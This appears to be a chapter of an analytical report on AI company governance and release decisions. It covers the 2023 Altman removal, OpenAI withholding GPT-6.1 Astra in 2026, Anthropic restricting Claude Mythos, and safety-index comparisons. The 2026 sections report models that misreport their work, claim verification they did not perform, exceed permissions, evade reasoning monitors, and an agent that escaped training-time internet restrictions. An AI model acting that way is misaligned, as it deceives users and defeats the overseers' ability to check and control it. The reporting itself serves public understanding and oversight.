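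Some gaps in the record result from legal rules. Companies can usually keep their lawyers' advice confidential, so any written advice from Kwon's department on GPT-4 Turbo may never become public. Sutskever's lawyer told him not to answer questions about who else had a second memo, in which Sutskever criticized Brockman. The published transcript of his deposition omits pages 133 to 165 and 170 to 299. Sutskever had sent the memo on Altman as a disappearing email because he feared it would leak, and other messages from that time may not have survived.

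OpenAI has also been selective about what it discloses. It often cites the conclusions of the independent review of Altman's dismissal but has not published the full findings. Zilis testified that her biggest concern was that the firm behind the review had not told the public what really happened. Leaks don't fully correct for this, because leakers also choose which documents to share. Tech Brew describes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation that drew on Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who now runs OpenAI's main competitor.

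More of the record may come out through other cases. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) reports that a judge ordered OpenAI to give the depositions of Altman, Brockman and Nadella to the plaintiffs in separate copyright litigation. Those plaintiffs want to know how commercial OpenAI's use of their work was, so they will probably emphasize different passages. The most useful documents for judging the releases would be the Deployment Safety Board's dated decisions and the minutes of the directors' meetings. The decisions could show whether Murati or Toner was right about GPT-4 Turbo, and the minutes might show whether any director had asked about a launch before it happened.

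## The 2023 removal and return of Sam Altman

In November 2023, four directors of OpenAI's nonprofit used their strongest power over the company to dismiss Altman as chief executive. Within five days, they had agreed to reinstate him, and most of them had given up their seats. The episode is the most direct test so far of whether a nonprofit's board can control an AI company against the wishes of its employees and investors.

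### The five days

The board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever, and the outside directors Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that Sutskever and the three outside directors signed a document on November 16 that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The outside directors held only half of the seats, so they needed Sutskever, who was also an employee, for a majority.

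OpenAI (2023) announced the dismissal the next day. The directors had concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered the board's work. They gave no examples. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he quit.

The directors spent the weekend discussing Altman's possible return while looking for somebody else to run the company. Murati, whom they had chosen to replace him, now supported Altman, and her text messages with him suggest that she had tried to rehire him. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the video site Twitch. In a statement that day they called their decision to remove Altman the "only path to advance and defend the mission".

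Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI. On Monday, Sutskever publicly expressed regret for his part in the dismissal and signed an employees' letter demanding that the board resign (Fortune, 2023). By that evening, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The three outside directors still refused to resign, but late on Tuesday they agreed to reinstate Altman. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Taylor and Summers joined.

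### What the directors objected to

Toner testified in 2026 that the dismissal had "no one single cause", according to Fortune (2026). She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to oversight. McCauley spoke of "repeated crisis events" and said others in the company were copying Altman's dishonesty.

Some of their examples involved releases, including the launch of ChatGPT without notice and the safety reviews that Altman had allegedly misreported. Others involved his financial interests. Field mentions his ownership stake in OpenAI's startup fund, and TechCrunch reports that directors worried about potential conflicts of interest he had not disclosed.

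One example concerned control of the board. Toner had published a paper that implied some criticism of OpenAI's safety policy. McCauley testified that Altman then misled another director by telling him that McCauley wanted Toner removed. If Toner had left without a replacement, OpenAI's own staff would have held three of the five remaining seats.

Altman told the jury that he was "not trying to deceive the board" and felt bad about the misunderstandings, according to *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026).

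McCauley said candor mattered so much to this board because its job was to oversee the for-profit company, and to do so it relied mainly on what the company's leaders told it. Once the directors doubted that information, they could no longer make informed decisions about anything, including a launch.

### Why the decision did not last

OpenAI's employees were weeks away from a chance to sell their shares when Altman was dismissed. Investors led by Thrive Capital planned to buy stock at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, but the dismissal put the deal in doubt, according to *OpenAI’s $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor). A stake worth $1 million at the previous share sale, which valued OpenAI at $29 billion, would have been worth about $3 million at the new price. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, some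 outside investors were considering writing their OpenAI equity down to zero.

Plans for the sale resumed as soon as Altman returned. Heeter and Clark, in *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*, put its size at up to $1 billion or possibly more. If current employees had sold all of the first $1 billion, they would have received about $1.3 million each on average. This gave them a strong reason to want Altman back, but it doesn't prove that they acted for the money. In their letter, they complained that the board had undermined both the mission and the company. Many had also worked with Altman for years and had heard no specific charge against him.

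Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. Nadella testified that within 24 hours Microsoft had finished the legal work for a subsidiary that could hire OpenAI's employees, and the company estimated that hiring them could cost nearly $25 billion, according to The American Bazaar. That was almost twice what Microsoft had invested in OpenAI, and about $32 million per employee. Microsoft also had access to OpenAI's intellectual property, so employees who moved there might have been able to continue much of their work.

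The directors also lost support by explaining so little. Courthouse News reports that Nadella told the court he couldn't get clear answers from them about their reasons, and that he called the handling of the affair "amateur city". Murati, who had supplied much of the evidence against Altman, pressed them for a fuller justification and would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought Murati could have done that by telling her staff what she had told the directors. In Toner's view, Murati was waiting to see how things would turn out and didn't realize that the outcome depended on her.

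Toner also testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the mission, according to Luciano-Adams. An example with invented numbers shows how it could have. Suppose the directors rated OpenAI 10 with its staff and a chief executive they trusted, 6 with its staff and Altman, and 0 with no staff. If q is the chance that the staff leave unless Altman returns, refusing to reinstate him is worth 10(1 − q) on average, which is more than 6 only if q is below 40%.

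Suppose that the departing staff would continue their work at Microsoft, under a board with no duty to humanity, and that the directors rated this outcome at −5. Holding firm is then worth 10(1 − q) − 5q, so it is the better choice only if q is below about 27%. Microsoft's offer also raised q, because it gave the staff somewhere to go together. Directors who cared only about the mission could therefore give in for its sake, like the well-meaning controllers in Weiss's example who release a product too early.

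Nobody knows how many employees would have resigned. They wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*, and signing carried little risk when nearly everyone else had signed. Some might have stayed if the directors had waited another week.

### Legal authority and practical power

The board kept its legal authority for all five days. Investors had put billions of dollars into OpenAI but had no vote on Altman's dismissal and could not remove the directors who had voted for it. Even after Sutskever changed sides, the outside directors could outvote him three to one. At the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt highlighted the board's authority by having Altman confirm that the old board had dismissed him, rehired him and appointed its own successors.

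The directors' practical power depended on other people's cooperation. They needed an interim chief executive who would defend them, engineers who would keep working, and a supplier that would keep providing computing power. By Monday, they could not be sure of any of these. Altman said on a podcast in 2024 that the board had the legal ability to fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure.

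People with no right to choose OpenAI's directors also influenced who joined the new board. At the trial, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo pressed Altman about his conditions for returning, which included replacing the board and vetting a new one with Nadella's approval. GeekWire describes messages in which Microsoft executives discussed the new board.

The old directors got some concessions in return. Altman and Brockman came back without their board seats, and D'Angelo kept his. Altman rejoined the board only in March 2024, after an outside review. At the same time, OpenAI strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up an anonymous whistleblower hotline. Both changes addressed problems the old directors had raised, which suggests that their successors took at least some of the complaints seriously.

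### Could any board have held out?

One explanation of the reversal is that the structure itself failed, because it kept shareholders from controlling the board but could not keep employees and Microsoft from leaving. The theory of amoral drift would explain the reversal this way. The speed of the reversal supports this explanation, as does Toner's testimony, since she changed her mind in response to a rival job offer, not new evidence about Altman.

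Toner and McCauley drew a similar lesson in a 2024 article quoted by TIME, writing that self-regulation by AI companies will end up unenforceable, "especially under the pressure of immense profit incentives". McCauley told the court that the failure at OpenAI was a reason for stronger government regulation. Their experience makes their view worth hearing, but they also have an interest in this explanation because it puts less blame on their own handling of the dismissal.

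Staff at any company can threaten to quit, but OpenAI's structure may have made the problem worse. Directors of a conventional startup usually own shares, so employees can assume they don't want to destroy the stock's value. OpenAI's outside directors held no equity. In their letter, employees complained that the board had said letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". A charity's directors could defend that position, since a charity may properly close a harmful project, but it was likely to alarm people whose savings depended on the company.

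### The directors' mistakes

The outside review best supports another explanation, that the directors had enough power but used it badly. The new board hired the law firm WilmerHale in December 2023, and the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's published summary, it concluded that the old board had acted within its broad discretion but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". It also found that the directors had acted hastily, without warning important stakeholders, investigating fully or giving Altman a chance to respond. The directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilize the company.

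The directors could have avoided some of this. They could have used Sutskever's 52-page memo to prepare a summary for senior staff and Microsoft, and found out before November 17 whether Murati would publicly support them. They might also have waited until the share sale closed, though that would have left a chief executive they distrusted in charge.

The board had reasons for secrecy, however. Toner has said the directors expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them if he learned of their plans, and his success in rallying support afterward makes that fear look reasonable. Publishing the board's evidence could also have exposed the executives who supplied it, so a board that depends on confidential complaints may be unable to explain a decision to the people whose support it needs.

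WilmerHale's conclusions need some caution as well. The directors who commissioned the review and received its findings owed their seats to the agreement that brought Altman back. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check how the lawyers weighed the evidence about Altman's honesty. The review's criticism of the board's procedure is easier to accept because it matches Nadella's and Murati's sworn testimony.

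Better preparation would probably have won the directors more time and perhaps some allies, but it is less clear that it would have kept Altman out. Murati knew the case against him better than almost anyone, and she still wanted him to remain chief executive. According to Khaleej Times, she told the court that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". If she agreed with much of the criticism but thought removing him was too dangerous, a fuller explanation might not have persuaded the rest of the staff.

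### A quarrel about management?

Murati said her own concerns were "completely management related". WilmerHale likewise found that the dismissal was not caused by worries about product safety or the pace of development. On this account, the directors fell out with an executive they found hard to work with, and AI safety had little to do with it.

Safety may still have been part of the directors' reasons for removing Altman. WilmerHale also found that their public statement had accurately described their reasons, and in it they said that Altman's lack of candor kept them from doing their job, which at OpenAI included overseeing safety. Toner and McCauley's examples involved safety reviews, although they may have cited these as evidence of dishonesty and not because they thought a particular model was dangerous. During the crisis, Murati wrote to Altman that the directors did not want his "hand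 on agi". If she reported their view correctly, they were thinking about more than his management style.

Management problems can also affect releases. Field quotes a list of complaints that Murati wrote in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out. In it, she wrote that OpenAI's leaders talked most about bringing in $100 million, and that Altman thought any way of reaching that figure would do. She also complained of constant pressure to do everything fast, which leaves staff less time for careful testing.

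The dismissal is best understood as a dispute over whether the directors could believe their chief executive. Directors need reliable information to oversee a release, so the dispute affected safety even if nobody was arguing about a launch that week. Campbell, who stayed at OpenAI until 2024, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to Local News Matters.

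### What it implies for blocking a release

A board needs less cooperation from employees to halt a launch than to replace a chief executive. Shear could not run OpenAI without engineers, but a model stays unreleased if nobody acts. Employees who quit in protest would have no right to take the model with them. They could build a similar one elsewhere, but that would take time unless their new employer already had rights to the technology, as Microsoft did.

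Employees would also have less reason to revolt. If a delay lowered OpenAI's value by 5%, someone with $3 million in shares would lose $150,000 on paper, while the company's collapse would wipe out the full $3 million. A revolt is more likely if the board wants to withhold the company's most valuable model indefinitely, or withholds it just before a share sale.

To avoid the mistakes of 2023, directors in that situation would want a senior executive who was ready to defend the decision in public and an explanation that staff and major partners could check. The explanation may be harder to give than it was in Altman's case. If testers find that a model helps novices grow a virus, the most convincing evidence may be too dangerous to share.

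The weekend after Altman's removal, Anthropic's investors and clients asked Brian Israel, its general counsel, whether the same thing could happen there, and he told them it could not. Anthropic's trustees can't dismiss its chief executive directly, which makes a sudden removal less likely. But employees could still threaten to leave if the board blocked a launch.

The events of 2023 can't show how employees would respond to a board decision to delay or give up a product, because the directors weren't asking them to do either. Since 97% of the staff signed the letter, the signers almost certainly included people who worked on safety. Some of them might have supported the board if it had been holding back a model they also thought was dangerous.

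## Releases held back in 2026

In September 2026, eleven months after its profit cap ended, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, a flagship model it had planned to launch within weeks. Anthropic had withheld its strongest model from the general public that spring. Both companies cited safety, and neither limited its investors' returns at the time.

### OpenAI slows down in August

On August 7, OpenAI concluded that its GPT-6 Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI would slow the model's development until the right safeguards were in place, as the framework required, and had voluntarily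 told the White House.

OpenAI was already holding back some training because of the Hugging Face break-in. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for good results. The company held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28. It released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, but at first let only a small group of testers use it for advanced cybersecurity work.

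OpenAI said the new security rules had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". The new monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing power needed for the work it covered. OpenAI had not announced a launch date for GPT-6 Astra, so it is unclear how late the model was.

OpenAI used the time partly to test the model. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes an experiment that imitates the Hugging Face attack by giving a model a very hard hacking task surrounded by tempting targets. Without its usual safeguards, the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went after those targets in 56% of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI doesn't say how much of this improvement came from the extra weeks.

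According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to try. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found the model more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorized attacks in simulations. OpenAI thought its safeguards were sufficient and released the model anyway.

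### The September training pause

On September 20, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but that OpenAI did not stop the run until about two and a half hours later. Under the procedure OpenAI published in August, staff who receive a top-priority alert should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If this alert was top-priority, the run went on for nearly two hours too long.

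OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions while searching US government websites over the summer. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company as saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". The company also expected to have to pause again as AI developed.

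A training pause delays future models but does not determine whether a company releases one that already exists. GPT-6.1 Astra was not the model in the September 20 incident, and the pause did not cover it, so OpenAI had to decide separately whether to launch it.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to use GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, from October. The company built the model to handle harder tasks with less human help, according to Stanciuc's *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (2026). It also produced better writing than its predecessors, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI откладывает выпуск модели GPT-6.1 Astra из-за опасений по поводу безопасности* (2026).

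OpenAI's researchers found in testing that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes gave users false accounts of what it had done. It also exceeded its permissions, for example by starting a task without asking or trying to use outside services when this might have been unsafe.

On September 28, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in these two respects. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain on the trade-off: users don't want a "lazy" model that gives up when a task gets hard, but a more persistent model may also push past the limits they set. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models but worse at staying within its limits.

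OpenAI dropped this version altogether, though the Associated Press described the decision as a delay. According to InfoCity, OpenAI planned to train the underlying model further and use it for later GPT-6 models, so it probably kept much of the value of its work.

The next day, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model that came close to GPT-6 Astra's performance at a fifth of the price per token, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Sol*. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* gives its results on two safety tests:

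| | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures in a stress test of computer use | 17.4% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Attempts to get around a warning | 64.4% | 23.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-6.1 Sol did worse than GPT-6 Astra on both tests but much better than GPT-6 Sol, the model it replaced. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model it would have replaced. OpenAI may therefore have been following a rule that a new model must not behave worse than its predecessor.

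GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, fits this rule less well. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That resembles one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

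The fault may have been milder in the new model, or OpenAI may have been less willing to hold back a second flagship. Neither Jain's statement nor the news reports give test scores for GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is hard to tell. GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI released that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns a model's ability to help develop better AI. OpenAI said it had applied its strongest safeguards yet.

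The delay was fairly short. GPT-6.2 Astra came out about two to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have, and in the meantime customers could use GPT-6 Astra or the new Sol. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertised GPT-6.2 Astra as better than GPT-6 Astra at professional work and 20% cheaper per token.

### Who made the decision

According to the public record, OpenAI's staff held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Beaumont, in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*, attributes the concerns to the company's researchers, and Jain explained the decision to the press. Beaumont, Stanciuc and CBS News don't mention the Safety and Security Committee or the Foundation's board, and neither do OpenAI's posts about the August slowdown and the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

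The committee may still have played some part. It was already overseeing the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, another case of models exceeding their limits. OpenAI had said that executives would brief it on safety evaluations for major releases, and this launch was only days or weeks away. Paul Christiano, who has worked on this kind of problem, had joined the committee earlier that month. But this shows only that the committee had the opportunity and the expertise to ask about the model. Kolter testified that the committee had formally requested two delays, but he did so in May, too early to be referring to this release.

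OpenAI's executives could also have reached this result without the committee, by agreeing with the testers. In that case, the company's ordinary safety process worked, and nobody had to use the nonprofit's power to halt a release.

### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in early April 2026 and offered it only to selected organizations through its Project Glasswing program. The company said AI models could now outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the program began with nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organizations, including power, water and telecom companies. It chose partners where a successful attack on their software could be catastrophic.

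Anthropic said it would not make the model widely available until it had "highly robust safeguards" against misuse. Later in June, it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer restrictions, for selected organizations. The two share an underlying model, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use*. Fable 5 adds classifiers, programs that detect requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic expected these handoffs in fewer than 5% of sessions. The public therefore waited two to three months for most of the capabilities of this class of model, and Anthropic continued to restrict the rest.

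The restrictions mainly targeted people who might misuse the model. Anthropic was more tolerant of the model's own misconduct. In tests, it found that the model behind Fable 5 had described work as verified "end-to-end" without running it, and had once tried to pass off its code changes as a human's to avoid a second review. These faults resemble those OpenAI found in GPT-6.1 Astra, but Anthropic still released Fable 5. OpenAI's standard may have been stricter, or its model may have misbehaved more often.

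Engadget attributes the decision to restrict Mythos to Anthropic but does not name the person who approved it or mention the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the company's October 2024 policy, Dario Amodei and Jared Kaplan would have approved a release and informed the board and the trust beforehand. If that procedure still applied in April, the trustees knew about the plan but had no power to approve or reject it.

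The trust's directors couldn't have outvoted the others either. Anthropic announced the restricted release of Mythos shortly before their brief majority on the board began, and released Fable 5 after it had ended. They could have influenced both decisions by argument, but Anthropic's executives and staff most likely deserve the credit for restricting Mythos.

An ordinary company would also have had good reasons to limit access to Mythos. If criminals had used it to break into banks or hospitals, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and probably new regulation. Some of its partners stood to gain from the restriction because it gave them time to fix their software before attackers could use the model. One of them, Amazon, was also a large shareholder, so at least one major investor had a reason to welcome a slower release.

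Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power for a wider launch. When it released Fable 5, it planned to charge subscribers extra for the model after June 22, until it had enough capacity to include it in their plans again. That was two months later, so it is only indirect evidence about April. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares and submitted its first draft documents in June. An offering gives a company reason to avoid a scandal, but also to show as much revenue as possible.

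Government pressure is a weaker explanation for the original restriction, because much of that pressure came afterward. Engadget reports that the announcement of Mythos seemed to make the Trump administration reconsider its position on regulation. The president was then expected to sign an order on sharing information about software flaws that AI had found, but the signing was postponed after he and the technology industry objected.

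Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* notes that Google, whose parent is a conventional corporation, also gives only vetted users access to a version of Gemini with fewer cybersecurity restrictions. A company evidently doesn't need a special corporate structure to decide that some hacking abilities are too dangerous to sell to everyone.

Anthropic also held back some training. In mid-August, it argued that following the safeguards in a 186-page report would let it avoid pausing its most capable models (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). By September 2, it had revealed a temporary pause in some advanced training amid concern about rogue agents (Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The same concern was affecting OpenAI, which suggests that the rogue-agent incidents contributed more to these pauses than either company's structure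 did.

### Other reasons to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra

Recent incidents are the most convincing alternative explanation for OpenAI's decision too. GPT-6.1 Astra's main faults were exceeding its permissions and misreporting what it had done. OpenAI had spent the summer explaining why its test agents had entered systems without permission, and had disclosed more cases three days before Jain's statement. If a model on sale had then broken into a customer's systems, OpenAI could not have claimed it had no warning.

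Even a board that cared only about profit might have withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Suppose that selling the model until its successor was ready would have added $500 million to profits, and that a serious incident would have reduced OpenAI's value by 1%, or about $8.5 billion at its valuation in May. The launch would then have been worthwhile only if the chance of such an incident was below about 6%. The $500 million is invented, but the potential gain was probably small because OpenAI had other strong models to sell.

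Some customers would have liked a model that wrote better and didn't give up on long tasks. But a business that uses an agent to edit its code needs to know what the agent has changed, so a model that misreports its work is both a worse product and less safe.

The lawsuits could have influenced the decision only if OpenAI knew about them, or expected them, by late September. California and the nonprofits sued in November, too late to have been a direct cause. Florida's suit is a more plausible influence, because the state had already filed it and asked a judge to restrict OpenAI's development of new models. When OpenAI announced its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra, a spokesperson promised to work with Florida and other states on rules for the whole industry, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*. Releasing a model that had done badly in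 safety tests would have made Florida's case easier to argue, but there is no public evidence that the suit affected the decision.

Federal pressure was mixed. President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", but he was due to meet AI executives the day after OpenAI's announcement. In July, members of Congress had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act that would require companies to be able to shut down their models, according to Rep. Lieu's office. OpenAI said on August 7 that it would slow GPT-6 Astra. TechSpot wondered whether a threat from Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced that decision, but the Sanders post it reproduces is dated August 10.

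A planned share offering explains the August slowdown better than it explains the September decision. Axios wrote in August that both companies were preparing to go public. But in mid-September Altman ruled out an offering in 2026, citing safety, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. He later said he wanted to pursue the company's goals without the pressures of being newly public. OpenAI therefore had less need to impress the stock market when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, though its private investors still wanted the company to grow.

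Earlier in September, Altman and Amodei had also called for the whole industry to slow down. After that, launching a flagship that behaved worse than the last one would have embarrassed Altman. OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it had often presented new products, was the next day. The company gave up a chance to show its best model there, which suggests that it took the test results seriously.

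These explanations don't rule out sincere concern for the public. Jain's team may have objected because the model was unsafe, and executives may have agreed partly because they feared a scandal. But the explanations leave little reason to think an ordinary company in OpenAI's position would have launched the model on schedule.

### Restraint without a cap

OpenAI's decision not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra shows that the company didn't need a profit cap to hold back a valuable model, since its investors could have kept everything they earned from the launch. OpenAI had also withheld GPT-2 before it adopted the cap, but GPT-2 earned nothing, whereas OpenAI had built GPT-6.1 Astra for its main products.

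A profit cap could still make restraint more likely, even if companies can show restraint without one. One decision can't test that claim, and this one would have been a poor test because a cap hardly changes investors' interest in a few weeks of sales. A cap would matter more if OpenAI had to give up a model worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

A nonprofit has controlled OpenAI's work since 2015 and still did in September 2026. The decision about releasing GPT-6.1 Astra therefore can't show that nonprofit control is irrelevant, because OpenAI has made no release decisions without that control for comparison.

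Nonprofit control could have affected the decision even if no director spoke about it. Executives who expected Kolter and Christiano to ask about deception would have had less reason to propose the launch. Researchers may also have raised concerns more readily because they knew a committee that could stop a release might read their results. There is no direct evidence that either happened.

The dates of any briefings would help show whether the committee influenced the decision. If executives dropped the model before anyone told the committee about the test results, it could have influenced them only through what they expected it to do. If executives still wanted to launch when they briefed the committee and changed their minds after its questions, GPT-6.1 Astra would be the first named model whose release a mission-bound body is known to have stopped. California's attorney general could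 ask about the timing at his office's regular meetings with OpenAI.

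## Comparing companies with different structures

OpenAI has never released a model outside its nonprofit's control, so the effect of that control may be easier to see by comparing OpenAI with companies that have other structures. If a mission-driven structure makes a company more cautious, OpenAI and Anthropic should make different release decisions from Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI.

### A study of three companies

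A study by the legal scholar Maroussia Lévesque, published by the AI Now Institute, a research group, on November 19, 2026, examines whether corporate structure affected the conduct of three companies. It compares OpenAI and Anthropic, both now public benefit corporations (PBCs), with Google DeepMind's parent, Alphabet, a traditional for-profit corporation. Lévesque concludes that all three "ultimately move to the beat of the market" and resolve any tension in favor of their financial interest.

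The study's explanation is that AI is expensive. A company that spends more than it earns needs investors, regardless of any commitment to humanity in its charter. Anthropic had an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. In *Coming Soon*, an announcement of the study, Lévesque (2026) expected stock market listings to weaken the mission further, but also to give activists new tools, such as shareholder campaigns and the disclosures that securities law requires.

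The announcement also gives a narrower version of the conclusion, that corporate structure "alone" does not force AI companies to keep to their missions. Evidence from three companies can support this version, because a few cases of a mission-driven company putting money or speed first are enough. OpenAI's rushed testing of GPT-4o is probably one such case.

The broader claim that companies always put their financial interest first needs much more evidence, and a single clear exception would refute it. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a set of safety ratings from a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, describes a possible exception. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. The refusal may have helped Anthropic keep its staff and reputation, but the company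 still had a strong financial reason to sign.

Structure could affect release decisions even if the three companies behaved identically. Alphabet can pay for much of its AI work from its advertising business, while OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors. A mission-driven structure might be holding back a company that is under more pressure than Alphabet, and the two effects could cancel out.

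Alphabet is also an odd choice to represent ordinary companies. Whitehead writes in *The IPO wave will enshrine the AI gods' control over the future* that Alphabet and Meta pioneered the share structures that let technology founders keep voting control with a minority of the equity. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has a similar structure. Outside shareholders therefore cannot direct any of the leading American developers. Comparing OpenAI or Anthropic with Alphabet, Meta or xAI mostly shows how control by a mission-bound body differs from control by a powerful founder, and provides little evidence of what investors would do if they were in charge.

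### What the safety ratings measure

The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index covers nine companies and 37 indicators, grouped into six domains. The institute's staff collected evidence up to June 3 from public documents, news reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew best. They graded against fixed standards and could weight the indicators within a domain as they chose. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.0 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them, first within each domain and then across all six.

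| Company | Structure | Overall score | Risk assessment | Governance and accountability | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | PBC with a trust | 2.66 | C+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | PBC controlled by a nonprofit | 2.28 | C+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | Part of a for-profit company | 2.01 | C+ | C- | B- |
| Meta | For-profit company | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D+ |
| xAI | Part of a for-profit company | 0.65 | D- | F | D |

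The other four companies, three Chinese and one French, are all ordinary for-profit companies and scored between 0.33 and 0.88.

The two companies with mission-driven structures came first and second. But OpenAI finished only 0.27 points ahead of Google DeepMind, while the for-profit companies are spread over 1.68 points, from Google DeepMind down to Mistral. The differences among for-profit companies therefore matter much more to these scores than whatever separates OpenAI from Google DeepMind.

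The ranking is also partly circular as evidence about structure, because one of the four governance indicators is whether a company's legal setup puts safety ahead of profit. Anthropic can therefore earn credit for having a trust even if the trust has never changed anything. This matters little, since without the governance domain Anthropic's average is still about 2.6, OpenAI's about 2.3 and Google DeepMind's about 2.0.

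The bigger problem is that the index rewards published documents. The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. Ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing, and one of those is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A company that tested its models thoroughly but published little would score badly. A company with a public mission has more reason to publish, because it has to persuade people it is keeping its promises.

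None of the indicators measures how often a company delayed, restricted or withheld a model. Risk assessment comes closest to release decisions, because its grades are based on the tests companies ran on their flagship models, not on what they promised to do. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all received a C+ for risk assessment.

Scores also change when a company's structure doesn't. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published in December, Meta scored 1.10 and xAI scored 1.17. By the following July, Meta had gained 0.22 points while remaining the same kind of company. xAI had lost 0.52, though some of that may reflect two new indicators and its failure to return the survey. OpenAI's score barely changed, but both editions came out after its recapitalization, so comparing them doesn't measure the recapitalization's effect.

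The best evidence in the index for Lévesque's view is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this as the erosion of a voluntary safety system before governments had a durable replacement. Four competing companies with very different structures retreated from similar commitments, which suggests that competition influenced them more than structure did. Still, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some training within about two months of the index, so weakening a pledge did not rule out a pause.

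The companies differ more clearly in who has formal authority. The institute found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of executives. Reviewers noted that Meta's safety framework gives its board no power over deployment, and that xAI has no defined decision-maker. They also criticized OpenAI for letting executives overrule its internal Safety Advisory Group, but a committee of OpenAI's board has a contractual right to halt a launch.

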